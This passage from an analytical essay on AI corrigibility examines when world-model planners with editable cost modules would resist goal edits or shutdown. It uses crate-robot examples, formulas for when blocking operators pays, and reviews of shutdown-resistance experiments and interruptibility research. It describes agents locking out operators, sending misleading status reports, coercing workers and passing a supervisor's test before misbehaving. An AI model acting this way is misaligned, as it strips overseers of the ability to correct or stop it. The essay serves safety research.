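LeCun accepted that designers can't predict every consequence of an objective, and concluded that objectives must therefore be updatable. He suspected that he and Russell disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing powerful systems whose objectives were both badly designed and impossible to modify. The rest of his case depends on modifiability, since mistakes in the cost and missing guardrails are tolerable because people can fix them later. If a capable planner had a reason to block those fixes, both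 problems would be harder to tolerate.

### Tea instead of coffee

In a variant of the off-switch example, an operator edits the robot's cost instead of switching the robot off. The robot is going to make coffee and can reach the kitchen by either of two equally long corridors. The operator is sitting in one of them with a keyboard. If the robot passes, the operator will remember that the guests prefer tea and change the cost to favor making tea.

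An edit-ignoring planner predicts that it will make coffee whichever corridor it takes, so it has no preference between them. An edit-accounting planner predicts that it will make tea if it passes the operator. Tea is worthless under its present cost, so it takes the other corridor. A future-scored planner would score the tea using the new tea-making cost. It therefore has no reason to avoid the change, and if tea is easier to make than coffee, it has a reason to take the corridor that passes the operator.

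All three robots keep the cost in the same module and accept edits from the same keyboard. They differ in which cost they use to score an imagined future and in who they assume will choose the later actions. Storing the goal outside the agent made no difference in the grid of rocks and diamonds either, where the edit-accounting agent still walked around the user.

Between planning rounds, no part of the planner acts to preserve the cost, as the hopeful case says. But the robot in the example chooses at the fork in the corridor, during an ordinary planning round, with the old cost still in force. If the operator ran after it and typed in the new cost anyway, it would start making tea at once, without resisting. Swapping costs without warning and checking that the behaviour changes therefore shows that the input works, but will never reveal this kind of resistance. A test for resistance has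 to give the planner some sign that an edit is coming and something it could do about it.

LeCun's point about the finished task holds if the goal is simply to have delivered one cup, because an edit after delivery can't undo the delivery. But a receding-horizon planner doesn't stop when it reaches its goal. If the cost is distance from a photograph of a cup on a table, the planner keeps minimizing that distance after the cup is in place, and an edit that sends the robot elsewhere could let someone move the cup and increase the distance. Engineers have to make the cost expire to get the result LeCun describes. Even then, the planner could still have a reason to resist edits before delivery, when an operator who notices a mistake most needs to intervene.

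### Which planners ignore edits by default?

#### Searching over lists of actions

The planner in V-JEPA 2-AC and most of the other latent planners search over fixed lists of actions. This is called open-loop search, because the actions in a candidate plan don't depend on what happens along the way. Suppose the world model correctly predicted that an operator would type in a new cost at step 3. The plan's actions from step 4 onwards would stay the same, and the present cost would still score the outcome. The edit could change the predicted total cost only through some other effect on the world, for instance if the operator had to stand in the robot's way to type.

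These planners are therefore edit-ignoring by default, although nobody designed them that way for safety. They assume they will carry out the whole list of planned actions, which is false even when no one edits anything, because they plan again after every action.

The default has a drawback that gives engineers an ordinary reason to abandon it. In the pick-and-place tests, V-JEPA 2-AC pursued three goal photographs on a fixed schedule. While it was minimizing the distance to the first photograph, it gained nothing by gripping the cup in a way that would suit the second. A future-scored planner that looked further ahead would score each step by the photograph due at that step, so it could prepare for the switch and would probably do better. This is harmless as long as the schedule is fixed, but if the robot's actions could affect when the photographs changed, the planner would have a reason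 to bring the easier ones forward.

#### Searching through branches

LeCun's slides also list graph search, dynamic programming and Monte Carlo tree search as ways to find a plan. These methods consider branches, so a later action can depend on what has happened by then. The calculation therefore explicitly includes the planner's later choices and must have a way to make them. A chess program, for example, uses the same evaluation to pick its next move and its own later moves in the imagined game.

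If a programmer represented an operator's edit as a move by another player, an ordinary tree search would still choose its own later moves by the present evaluation, even in branches where the edit has happened. This would make it edit-ignoring. An edit-accounting planner would have to choose the moves after an edit by the new cost and then score the result by the old one, which a programmer is unlikely to set up by accident. It is much easier to create a future-scored planner by accident, because the programmer only has to store the current cost as part of the state and have the search read the cost of each step from there.

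#### Search guided by a learned policy

Searching every branch takes too long, so many systems use a trained network to suggest which actions to try. LeCun and Manyika describe chess and Go programs in which one component generates promising moves, another evaluates them, and the search prunes the rest. LeWAM does something similar with robot actions.

The policy's suggestions determine which plans the search considers, but the cost still determines which one is chosen. If the policy makes its suggestions for the present goal, the planner remains edit-ignoring in how it scores plans. But the suggestions can reflect habits from the policy's training. Suppose developers trained the policy by rewarding finished tasks, and operators sometimes interrupted a task by changing the goal. Runs in which the robot happened to keep away from operators would have finished more often, so the policy might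 learn to suggest keeping away. An engineer who read the cost module would find no sign of this habit. Search in LeWAM would have difficulty removing it, because LeWAM penalizes plans that stray far from the policy's suggestions. No one has reported a habit of this kind in LeWAM, whose policy was trained under other conditions.

#### Planners with a critic

With a critic $V$ to cover everything beyond its horizon, the planner minimizes

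$$J(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1})=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_{\text{now}}(s_t,a_{t-1})+V(s_T).$$

The sum is the same as in open-loop search, and no edit affects it. $V$ summarises the behaviour beyond the horizon in a single number learned from data, so whether the planner ignores edits depends on which actions and costs the data contain.

| What the critic learns from | How the planner treats edits beyond its horizon |
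|---|---|
| Imagined futures in which the present planner minimizes the present cost throughout | Edit-ignoring |
| Records of real runs that include edits, scored afresh by the present cost | Edit-accounting |
| Records of real runs that include edits, with each cost as logged at the time | Future-scored |

One line of code in the training script could be the only difference between the last two rows. Either can affect behaviour only if the state contains some sign that an edit is likely, such as an operator at a keyboard. A critic trained on many tasks that ended badly after that sign would assign such states a high cost, and the planner would avoid them without predicting the edit itself.

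In LeCun's 2022 proposal, the critic learns from a memory of states and their intrinsic costs. The intrinsic terms never change, so their logged values match freshly computed ones. But their weights and the subgoals do change, and the robot's recorded actions would reflect those changes. A critic trained on such records would therefore account for edits to the goal. The slides add that reinforcement learning should adjust the world model or the critic only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. An edit in the middle of a task can cause this, so a system that followed this advice would learn from occasions when people had changed its goal.

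#### Planning at several levels

For long tasks, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of planners. His example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimizes the distance to Paris and decides that the traveller should first reach the airport. Reaching the airport becomes the goal for the level below, which decides that the traveller should go down to the street and take a taxi. Lower levels divide these steps further, down to muscle movements.

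The lowest level can be an ordinary open-loop search. A top-level action such as "get to the airport" is different because it assigns a task to other planners, and its result depends on what they do. A top-level world model has to learn from experience what usually follows such an assignment. If that experience included cases where operators redirected the system along the way, the model could learn that trips to Paris that pass the operators' desk often end somewhere else. The top level would still score outcomes by distance to Paris, so it would prefer a route that avoids the desk. It would be an edit-accounting planner, even though every level might run the same edit-ignoring search.

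The higher levels also look furthest ahead, so there is more time in which an edit could matter to them. LeCun's slides allow planning for the worst case as well as the average. A worst-case planner that had learned about edits would avoid the desk even if redirections were rare.

| Planner | Scores the imagined future by | Takes later actions from | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop search | The present cost | The candidate list | Edit-ignoring |
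| Tree search | The present evaluation | The same search | Edit-ignoring, unless the state includes the cost |
| Search guided by a policy | The present cost | The policy's suggestions and the search | Edit-ignoring in scoring; the suggestions may carry habits |
| Planner with a critic | The present cost, then the critic | Beyond the horizon, the runs in the critic's data | Depends on the data |
| Hierarchical planner | The present cost at the top | The lower levels, as past runs show them | Depends on the data at the higher levels |

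The simplest planners, including most of those running on real robots in 2025 and 2026, therefore have no reason to resist changes to their goals. This is because they search over lists of actions, and a replaceable cost is neither necessary nor sufficient for that kind of search. Engineers want to add a critic and a hierarchy for longer tasks, and either can lead a planner to expect edits to its cost without anyone intending it.

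### Language models with a goal in the prompt

Experiments on language-model agents come closest to a practical test. These agents get their task from a few sentences in a prompt, which operators can rewrite before every run without retraining the model. If supplying a goal at run time were enough to remove resistance, these agents would not resist.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned that the machine would shut down if the model went on to the next problem. The researchers checked whether the model allowed the shutdown or interfered with the shutdown mechanism. A later version of the paper reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models differed widely, and some interfered in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly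 told not to. The instruction's wording and position both affected the results. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came with the user's request.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The prompt told the models to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the three models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, stopped interfering. Schlatter and colleagues then tried their own, more emphatic instruction. It reduced the interference, but some models, including o3 and Grok 4, still interfered in some trials.

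Ambiguity probably explains much of the original result, but not all of it. Whether or not ambiguity was the cause, a model with a temporary goal acted against a shutdown to finish its task. The experiments therefore refute the general claim that an agent won't resist if its goal is merely an input.

The experiments on language models are much weaker evidence about planners with a separate cost module. Nobody can identify the cost that a language model was minimizing when it interfered with shutdown, or the futures it compared. It may have planned ahead, or it may have followed a habit from training that rewarded finished tasks. A learned policy might bring a similar habit to a planner's search. LeCun could even cite the results as support for his view that language models are unsafe because nothing in their construction binds them to an objective. In a planner with an explicit cost, the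 priority between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown would be a ratio of two weights, and moving the shutdown instruction to another part of the prompt couldn't change it. The experiments also tested shutdown in the middle of a task, not the replacement of one goal by another.

Some language-model systems come closer to the planners described here. LeCun and Manyika mention models that generate many candidate answers and have a separate network pick the best, which LeCun calls a very primitive form of search. In principle, researchers could swap the rating network during a task and see whether the candidates began to change in anticipation of the swap. The shutdown experiments did not separate generating answers from rating them in this way.

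There appears to be no published test of whether a planner with a learned world model and a separate cost would act to prevent an edit. The robot trials described earlier measured success at fixed or scheduled goals. A small first test could simulate the two-corridor problem with an operator whose edits appear in the training records. It would compare three copies of one planner, each with a critic trained on one of the three kinds of data in the table above. The copies would share a world model, search procedure and cost module, but if the analysis here is right, they would still choose different corridors.

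## What happens when the world model predicts the operators' edits?

Suppose a warehouse robot stores one crate per step and plans ten steps ahead. Its present cost counts only red crates. After four steps the operators will switch the cost to count only blue crates, and the robot's world model correctly predicts the switch. The robot could use one step to lock the operators out. Each crate of the colour that the cost counts at the time lowers the cost by one point.

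The three kinds of planner can share this forecast and still score the same plans differently.

| Planner | Work on | Spend a step blocking the edit | Spend a step bringing the edit forward | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-ignoring | 10 | 9 | 9 | Work on |
| Edit-accounting | 4 | 9 | 0 | Block |
| Future-scored, blue crates worth 2 | 16 | 9 | 18 | Bring the edit forward |

The edit-ignoring planner assumes that it will store red crates for all ten steps, whatever the operators type, so blocking would lose it a point and gain nothing. The edit-accounting planner expects to store four red crates and then six blue ones, which earn nothing under its present cost. The future-scored planner expects 4 points for the red crates and 12 for the blue. It does better by fetching the operator at once and storing nine blue crates.

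The planner's choice depends on how many points the new cost gives for each blue crate. If it gives *b* points, continuing to work scores 4 + 6*b*, blocking the edit scores 9 and hurrying it scores 9*b*. The planner blocks the edit when *b* is below 5/6, hurries it when *b* is above 4/3, and leaves the operators alone in between. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) reports similar behavior in simulations of a car factory, where an agent lobbied to delay changes that lowered its expected reward and to hasten changes that raised it. Operators could try to make the old and new goals equally rewarding, but most pairs of goals are harder to compare than red and blue crates.

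An accurate forecast of the operators' edits is harmless if it never affects how the agent scores its plans. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent with a perfect world model that still makes long-term plans as if its reward function will never change. In practice, several ordinary design choices can let the forecast affect the score.

### Reading the cost from the predicted terminal

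*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) analyzes a future-scored agent called ITF. Operators can send the running agent a new reward function through its input terminal. ITF scores each imagined step with the reward function it predicts the terminal will hold at that step.

The function at the terminal initially counts new paperclips, and the agent has two possible actions. The first makes 10 paperclips and leaves the terminal alone, so it scores 10 now and at most 10 at the next step. The second makes no paperclips but types in a new function that always returns 10^10000. If the next step counts for 0.9 as much as this one, the first action totals at most 19 and the second totals 0.9 × 10^10000, so the agent types in the new function.

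People might try to stop ITF, but even a 1% chance of winning a fight leaves an expected reward of about 10^9998, so it would start one. Holtman's safer version removes this incentive by scoring every imagined step with the reward function currently at the terminal.

The huge number affects how much the agent will risk, but the incentive to tamper doesn't depend on it. The crate robot prefers 18 points to 16, although no crate is worth more than 2. If hurrying the edit had only a 1% chance of success, the attempt would be worth 15.03 points on average, so the robot would keep working. A cap on the score can therefore rule out gambles that are unlikely to succeed, while leaving tampering attractive when it is reliable and loses few points.

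*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to agents that can't yet tamper safely. Such an agent would have reason to preserve itself, deceive people and gather power until it could. Even if the reward channel is switched off, a trained agent may keep pursuing the rewards its training led it to expect. This argument assumes that the agent's goal is reward itself. A weaker learner may just associate reward with doing what people ask.

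### Taking later actions from a self-model

A planner that accounts for edits must predict what it will do after an edit. In the car factory paper, Holtman makes this prediction by working out, at each imagined step, what a planner with the reward function in force at that step would choose. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also assumes that the best policy for a goal takes into account that the agent will pursue a different goal once someone changes it.

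Nobody has to program that calculation, because a learned self-model can have the same effect. Each entry in a system's log records what the system did in some situation. Holtman points out in the 2021 paper that a second learning system could use those entries to predict the first system's behaviour. None of the agents in that paper uses such a self-model for planning.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that have to predict one another. Predicting someone who is predicting you requires predicting yourself, so their theoretical agents forecast their own actions as well as their observations. The paper builds on an earlier design, Self-AIXI, which picks its next action by assuming that its learned self-model will choose all the later ones. A crate robot that planned this way, and had edits in its records, could learn to expect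 blue crates from step five. If it still scored them by the red-crate cost, it would get 4 points for continuing to work and 9 for blocking the edit.

Self-prediction does not always lead to this result. Meulemans and colleagues also define an ideal planner that contains a self-model but, unlike Self-AIXI, does not use it to fill in the later steps of a plan. It uses the policy it is searching for instead. That planner plans as if it will choose every later action itself, so with a fixed red-crate score it would expect to keep storing red crates.

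### Giving commands that others carry out

A planner that searches over a fixed list of actions can still account for edits if its actions are commands to lower-level controllers, as in the trip to Paris. Suppose the crate robot's top level gives the command "fill the next bay" and a controller chooses which crate to fetch. After the edit, the controller reads the new cost and fetches a blue crate.

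If the world model predicts this, a plan that repeats the command ten times scores only 4, so the top level blocks the edit.

The result that Everitt and colleagues proved for edit-ignoring planners does not cover this case, because it holds only if the reward function is private. The cost is not private when a lower-level controller reads it, because the top-level planner treats that controller as part of the world.

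The controller could also be a person. Suppose the robot asks a warehouse worker to bring crates, and the worker has heard about the switch. From the fifth step on, the worker brings blue crates, and the robot's red-crate score falls in the same way. Freezing the cost inside the robot's software would not help, because the worker is responding to the operators' decision.

### What the training logs record

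A world model learns what commands do from records of past runs, so its predictions depend on how those runs were logged. Suppose a supervising program replaced the robot's "store red" commands with "store blue" after some past edits. If the log pairs the original command with the result, the world model learns that "store red" produces a blue crate after an edit. Continuing to work then scores 4. If the log pairs the executed command with the result, the model learns only that "store blue" produces a blue crate, and it can still predict ten red crates from ten "store red" commands.

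*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a closely related problem in learning systems without a planner, where a supervisor, a fault or damage can replace the action the agent's policy chose. It compares four algorithms. Q-learning values an action by assuming the agent will take the best action next. Virtual Sarsa assumes the agent's own policy will choose the next action. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken next, including any replacement. An evolution strategy tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward.

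In one experiment, the agent could do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned one point more in either setting. Before any real run, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborted the real run, with a 3-point penalty.

Two smaller experiments used grids. In one, the agent could disable a switch that might interrupt it. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gave it a small reward but made many of its later moves random.

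| Algorithm | Task with a supervisor | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Choose the real task, exploit the flaw, get caught | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Retreats to the simulation and exploits the flaw there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Behaves well in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

Each algorithm produced the same result on the supervised task in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by passing the supervisor's test and then misbehaving. Langlois and Everitt prefer the two algorithms that were caught, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward function has a flaw.

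In these experiments, an override changes the agent's later actions but not its reward function. An edit-accounting planner treats an edit the same way, because it predicts that its later actions will change but scores them by its current cost. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an ordinary training choice can produce evasion without anyone programming a motive for it. They don't show how easily a planner with a learned world model would find the same strategies.

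Algorithms that leave the switch alone because they ignore overrides also fail to account for how drinking the whisky will spoil their later actions. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers treat the two cases differently in the training data, recording drunkenness as part of how the world works and a supervisor's intervention as a change to the agent's action.

Even with a correct format, the robot's records may be incomplete. A robot that obeys every edit never tries to store a red crate after the switch to blue, so its records don't show what would happen if it did. Holtman describes a world model that fits its records perfectly but ignores the commands in a candidate plan. It predicts what the robot's computer will output and moves the imagined arm to match.

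A world model that always ignored commands would be useless, because it would predict the same outcome for every plan. A model that ignored them only after an edit could work well in daily use and still predict blue crates from step five, which would give the robot a reason to block the edit. Occasional random actions, including some after edits, would help correct the model, as would a preference for simpler models.

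### When blocking pays

All the edit-accounting cases follow one rule. Let *H* be the planning horizon, *k* the number of steps until the edit, *p* the probability that the edit will come and *c* the number of steps that blocking takes. If the robot works on, it is sure of *k* points and gets the other *H* − *k* only if the edit doesn't come. Its expected score is

$$k+(1-p)(H-k)=H-p(H-k).$$

If it blocks, it gives up *c* steps of work and keeps the rest, for a score of *H* − *c*. It therefore blocks when

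$$p(H-k)>c.$$

With *H* = 10, *k* = 4 and *c* = 1, the condition is 6*p* > 1, which holds when the probability *p* exceeds one sixth. If blocking took three steps, *p* would have to exceed one half.

The rule assumes that the planner knows when the edit is due, that blocking always works and costs only time, and that the robot can finish blocking before the edit arrives, so *c* is at most *k*. It also assumes that work done after the edit is worthless by the old cost. If blocking succeeds with probability *q*, and a step after the edit is still worth a fraction *v* of a step before it, the condition becomes

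$$p\,q\,(1-v)(H-k)>c.$$

For example, if blocking works only half the time and blue crates are still worthless, the edit has to be more than one-third likely for resisting to be worthwhile. An edit that barely changes what the robot does has *v* close to 1 and gives it little reason to resist, so the robot is much less likely to resist minor adjustments to the weights than a new purpose.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reaches a similar rule for human oversight in general. The expected loss from human intervention is its probability times the damage it would do to the agent's goal, and the agent has an incentive to act only if some countermeasure is worth its cost. Countermeasures include removing the people in charge, influencing them, and making oneself indispensable. In the crate example, *c* should therefore be the cost of the least costly method that works, which might be a misleading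 status report instead of a locked door. Clark also counts the harsher response that an attempt might provoke.

The argument applies only if the agent gives the intervention no credit for correcting mistakes. Suppose that during an edit the operators also notice that the robot is stacking crates where they will fall, and they fix this. If enough red crates would otherwise be lost, the edit may save more points than it loses, even as measured by the present cost. An agent can be completely certain of its goal and still value overseers who catch its errors in pursuing it. But it may prefer that they fix the stacking and leave its goal alone.

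According to Clark, an agent has little to gain from managing its overseers if they rarely need to override it. This is somewhat reassuring for systems whose goals seldom change, but less so for a swappable cost module, whose main attraction is that operators can edit it often. The more often they edit it, the higher *p* becomes in the robot's records.

### What a short horizon changes

Even a planner that accounts for edits keeps working on its task if the edit lies beyond its planning horizon. But keeping the horizon short is not enough to make the planner safe, because a receding-horizon planner replans after every action, and each new plan reaches one step closer to the edit.

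Suppose the edit is certain and blocking takes *c* steps. The robot still has time to block as long as *k* is at least *c*, and blocking is worthwhile once *H* − *k* exceeds *c*. Both conditions hold when

$$c\le k<H-c.$$

Some value of *k* satisfies this whenever *H* > 2*c*. If the edit happens with probability *p*, the same reasoning gives *H* > *c* + *c*/*p*. Once the robot starts blocking, it has no reason to stop halfway, because the remaining cost falls and the edit gets closer.

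If the operators schedule the switch to blue crates for 100 steps from now, the robot has no reason to block at first. Blocking starts to score higher than not blocking after 92 steps, when the edit is eight steps away. Even then, the robot may keep working, because blocking at once and blocking at the last moment both score 9. It could store red crates for 99 steps and lock the operators out on the hundredth, so a trial that ended a few steps earlier would show only cooperation.

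These results assume that the world model predicts the edit in time for the robot to act, that blocking lasts, and that the robot gives up the same number of crates whenever it blocks. Operators could try to prevent the prediction by editing without notice. This works if the robot has no idea that edits happen, but a robot that has learned how often they happen may block them from the start. If an edit could follow any step with a fixed probability, blocking at once is better than continuing to work when that probability exceeds about 2.4%, because the expected number of red crates in ten steps without blocking then falls below 9.

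A short horizon does rule out slow or resource-intensive forms of resistance. The crate robot would never use five or more of its ten steps for blocking. Holtman lists short-sightedness as a possible safety feature for a similar reason, because a short-sighted agent won't develop capabilities that become useful only beyond its horizon. Such an agent would also be easier for people to defeat in a conflict. V-JEPA 2-AC looked only one action ahead in its robot trials, so it could not gain from a blocking action that took a whole step.

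But a critic can extend the horizon without a longer search. Suppose a critic gives later steps steadily less weight, multiplying by γ at each step, and correctly predicts the effects of edits. At the last moment when blocking is still possible, the planner compares *c* steps of work followed by nothing with *c* idle steps followed by work forever. It blocks if

$$\frac{\gamma^c}{1-\gamma}>\frac{1-\gamma^c}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is, if } \gamma^c>\tfrac12.$$

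The planner will spend up to 6 steps on blocking when γ = 0.9, and up to 68 when γ = 0.99. The search doesn't need to be any longer than before.

### Will world models learn to predict edits?

Work on the safety of world models mostly concerns prediction errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, examines how these errors affect decisions, for example when a wrong forecast makes an unsafe action look acceptable. In the crate example, by contrast, the robot blocks the operators because it correctly predicts the edit. With a less accurate model that missed the edit, it would have left them alone. Improving the predictions fixes the kind of errors the survey covers, but it can create a reason to resist edits if the planner uses any of the routes described above.

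*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that the model must be more accurate if the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this model will include the operators. But if their edits regularly interrupt long tasks, a model that leaves the operators out will make worse predictions, which ordinary training penalizes.

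The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe are a more direct step towards predicting overseers, since they model other agents that are modelling them in return. The same ability would let a system predict that its operators will notice a mistake and edit its goal. The proofs concern idealized agents, and the paper is mainly about cooperation, not resistance to correction. However, Meulemans and colleagues consider these agents a useful model for current systems built on foundation models, which also predict actions and observations together.

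In a warehouse, a world model trained on the right records might predict an edit from a simple sign, such as a delivery of blue crates, an operator walking towards the keyboard or the end of a shift. Engineers can check for this before letting the robot act by giving the model the same ten "store red" commands twice, once with such a sign in the starting image and once without it. If the sign lowers the predicted number of red crates from ten to four, the model's forecast of the edit is affecting the score.

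## Is being switched off the same problem as being given a new cost?

Suppose the warehouse operators plan to cut the crate robot's power after the fourth step instead of giving it a new cost. The robot uses open-loop search and assumes that its cost will never change, so it would ignore a coming edit. But its world model predicts the power cut. Ten "store red" commands now score only 4, because the last six move nothing. The robot therefore spends its first step locking the operators out, which raises its score to 9.

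A new cost and a shutdown relate to different parts of the prediction $s_t=f(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. A new cost changes which actions $a$ the system will choose later. Open-loop search takes those actions from its own candidate list, so its predictions don't account for the change. A shutdown changes what the actions achieve, which the world model $f$ predicts, so a planner with a good world model will allow for a shutdown just as it allows for a jammed wheel.

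Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the incentive to block a shutdown. Edit-accounting and future-scored planners also predict 4 crates if they keep working and 9 if they block the shutdown. An edit-accounting planner also scores a shutdown as worse than a minor edit, because a shutdown loses all six remaining crates.

Planners that add up distances can have the opposite problem. Suppose a robot arm is stuck 3 units from its goal for ten steps, and each step adds 3 to the cost, for a total of 30. If the programmer stops the sum when the power goes off, a shutdown after four steps reduces the total to 12, which gives the planner an incentive to cause one. If the sum covers all ten steps even after a shutdown, the total stays at 30 and this incentive disappears.

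Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such examples support general fears about shutdown. Thorstad argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on may turn out badly, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes would not treat disobeying them as neutral. Both points are sound, but they depend on what the cost contains. The crate robot's cost counts only crates, and the cost used by planners that pursue a goal photograph measures only distance, so neither includes a term for what the operators want.

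### Five requirements

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists the conditions an agent's utility function must meet for operators to be able to switch the agent off safely.

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
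5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third requirements conflict if designers just reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will press the crate robot's button. If nobody does, the robot will store 6 more crates. If somebody does, it shuts down and receives a bonus worth *S* crates. Leaving the button alone is worth 3 + *S*/2 on average. The robot can prevent the press with effort that leaves it time to store only 5 crates, so prevention is worth 5. The same effort could instead ensure the press, which is worth the full *S* because a robot that shuts down stores none of the 6 crates anyway. The robot prevents the press if *S* is below 4 and provokes it if *S* is above 6.

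Provoking people to press the button may be the more dangerous behaviour. They press it when an agent misbehaves, so an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do harm to make them press it. The safe range for the bonus also shrinks as people get easier to influence, and if influencing them took no effort, only a bonus of exactly 6 would be safe. Since the robot's prospects change as it works, designers would have to keep rebalancing the bonus.

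Soares and colleagues also consider penalizing the agent for blocking the button, which resembles LeCun's remedy in the coffee debate. They find this unsatisfactory because the agent still gains from staying on, and the penalty gives it a reason to look for methods that the wording doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread instead of fixing the heating coil.

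The fourth requirement matters for planners that direct other machines. If the crate robot has sent out three forklifts and they keep driving after someone presses its shutdown button, the operators have stopped only the crate robot.

### Interruptions that a learner ignores

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked how to interrupt a learning agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, a trip outside is worth roughly 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the operators consider the outdoor work more important.

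Their solution is to interrupt the agent by temporarily replacing its policy with another, such as "stand still" or "step back from the edge". To the learner, the world works as before and only the agent's actions have changed. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite any interruptions during learning, its own policy tends towards what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa in its usual form is not, but a small change makes it so. They also prove that an idealized agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible, so great intelligence does not by itself make an agent resist interruption.

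The guarantee requires the agent to sometimes ignore the button early in training. If operators always interrupted the agent at the same place, it might never learn what lies beyond that place. The agent is therefore designed to obey the button only with a certain probability, which rises to 1 over time.

Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to any rule for overriding actions, including rules that depend on the agent's whole policy. The reason is visible in the equation that Q-learning solves for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

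$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

$R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. The maximum is the value of the best available action in $s'$, even if a supervisor will force the agent to stand still there. Empirical Sarsa includes the forced pause, which lowers the score.

The analysis also distinguishes two ways of evading an override. An agent can move to a state where overrides restrict it less, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to intervene, for example by making itself look easy to interpret. Empirical Sarsa creates an incentive only for the first, because it accounts for overrides of later actions but not of the current one. An evolution strategy creates an incentive for both, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa create an incentive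 for neither.

However, the maximum in the equation does not stop Q-learning from learning to avoid a power cut. Once the power is off, even the best action stores no crates, so the state has a low value. A robot that stands still because its software replaced "store" with "wait" looks the same from outside as one whose motors are dead. But if the log records the executed "wait", Q-learning does not learn to avoid the software interruption, as with edits. Engineers can therefore decide whether a planner will treat a shutdown like an edit by choosing how to build and log it.

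### Sending a cost for standing still

Operators can stop the robot without cutting its power by sending it a cost function that is lowest when it does nothing. Holtman suggests an emergency button that sends such a function, prepared in advance, through the input terminal. Because this shutdown is an edit, a crate robot that plans without regard to edits has no reason to block the button, and it stops when the new cost arrives.

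An edit-accounting planner would still resist, because it expects to stand idle from the fifth step. The stop cost must also describe a safe way of stopping, which Soares and colleagues consider a hard problem in itself. If a system is halfway through constructing a building, halting all its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking everything apart could keep the system running for days. A replaceable cost helps here because operators can prepare one stop cost for an empty robot and another that makes a loaded robot put down its crate first.

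But the stop cost works only if the computer and the planner still work, so operators will want a power switch as well. If they usually cut the power soon after sending the stop cost, the world model may learn that the robot loses power after someone touches the button. Even an edit-ignoring robot would then have a reason to keep people away from the button.

### Leaving the button out of the plan

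Holtman's safety-interlock agent has a stop button that works in the real world but not in the imagined world it uses for planning. The agent's software records whether it is in "go" or "stop" mode. In stop mode, the agent does nothing at every later step or follows a prepared shutdown routine. The imagined world has no such modes, so the agent there keeps acting even if someone presses the button. The crate robot therefore expects 10 points whether or not someone presses the button, and only 9 if it uses a step to block the button.

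Two other triggers put the agent into stop mode. One is a time limit, in case the people in charge become unable to act. The other is a ceiling on the score the agent expects from its best plan, since a sudden rise in that score may mean the agent has become much more powerful. With a swappable cost, operators would have to reset the ceiling whenever they changed the scale of the score. If a new cost counted each crate as 2 points, the robot would expect 20 points from ordinary work, and a ceiling of 12 would stop it.

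Holtman argues that expecting an intelligent agent to eventually notice the interlocks and remove them confuses the real agent with the imagined one. Only the imagined agent maximizes the reward, and the interlocks don't exist in its world. This is a convincing argument against a direct incentive to remove the interlocks, but Holtman also describes an indirect one. The planner may gain by controlling people, and blocking the button may help it do so.

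Suppose the crate robot could double its output to two crates per step by threatening the warehouse workers into helping it. While the workers believe they can switch the robot off, they ignore the threat, so the robot wastes a step and scores 9. If it spends one step blocking the button and another making the threat, it stores 16 crates in the remaining eight steps, compared with the 10 it would store without making threats. The planner can choose this plan without predicting that the button would stop it, as long as it correctly predicts how people behave with and without a working button.

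Holtman's defence relies partly on the other safeguards. If the ceiling is 12, a plan worth 16 stops the robot before its first step. If the planner predicts that the operators will always reach the button before it can block them, it has no reason to try. If neither condition holds, the agent is unsafe. The objection applies equally to a stop cost, since a planner that ignores edits can also predict that people with no way to stop it are easier to coerce. A planner that works among people has to predict what they will do, even if engineers remove the button from its plan.

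### Training agents not to prefer a longer run

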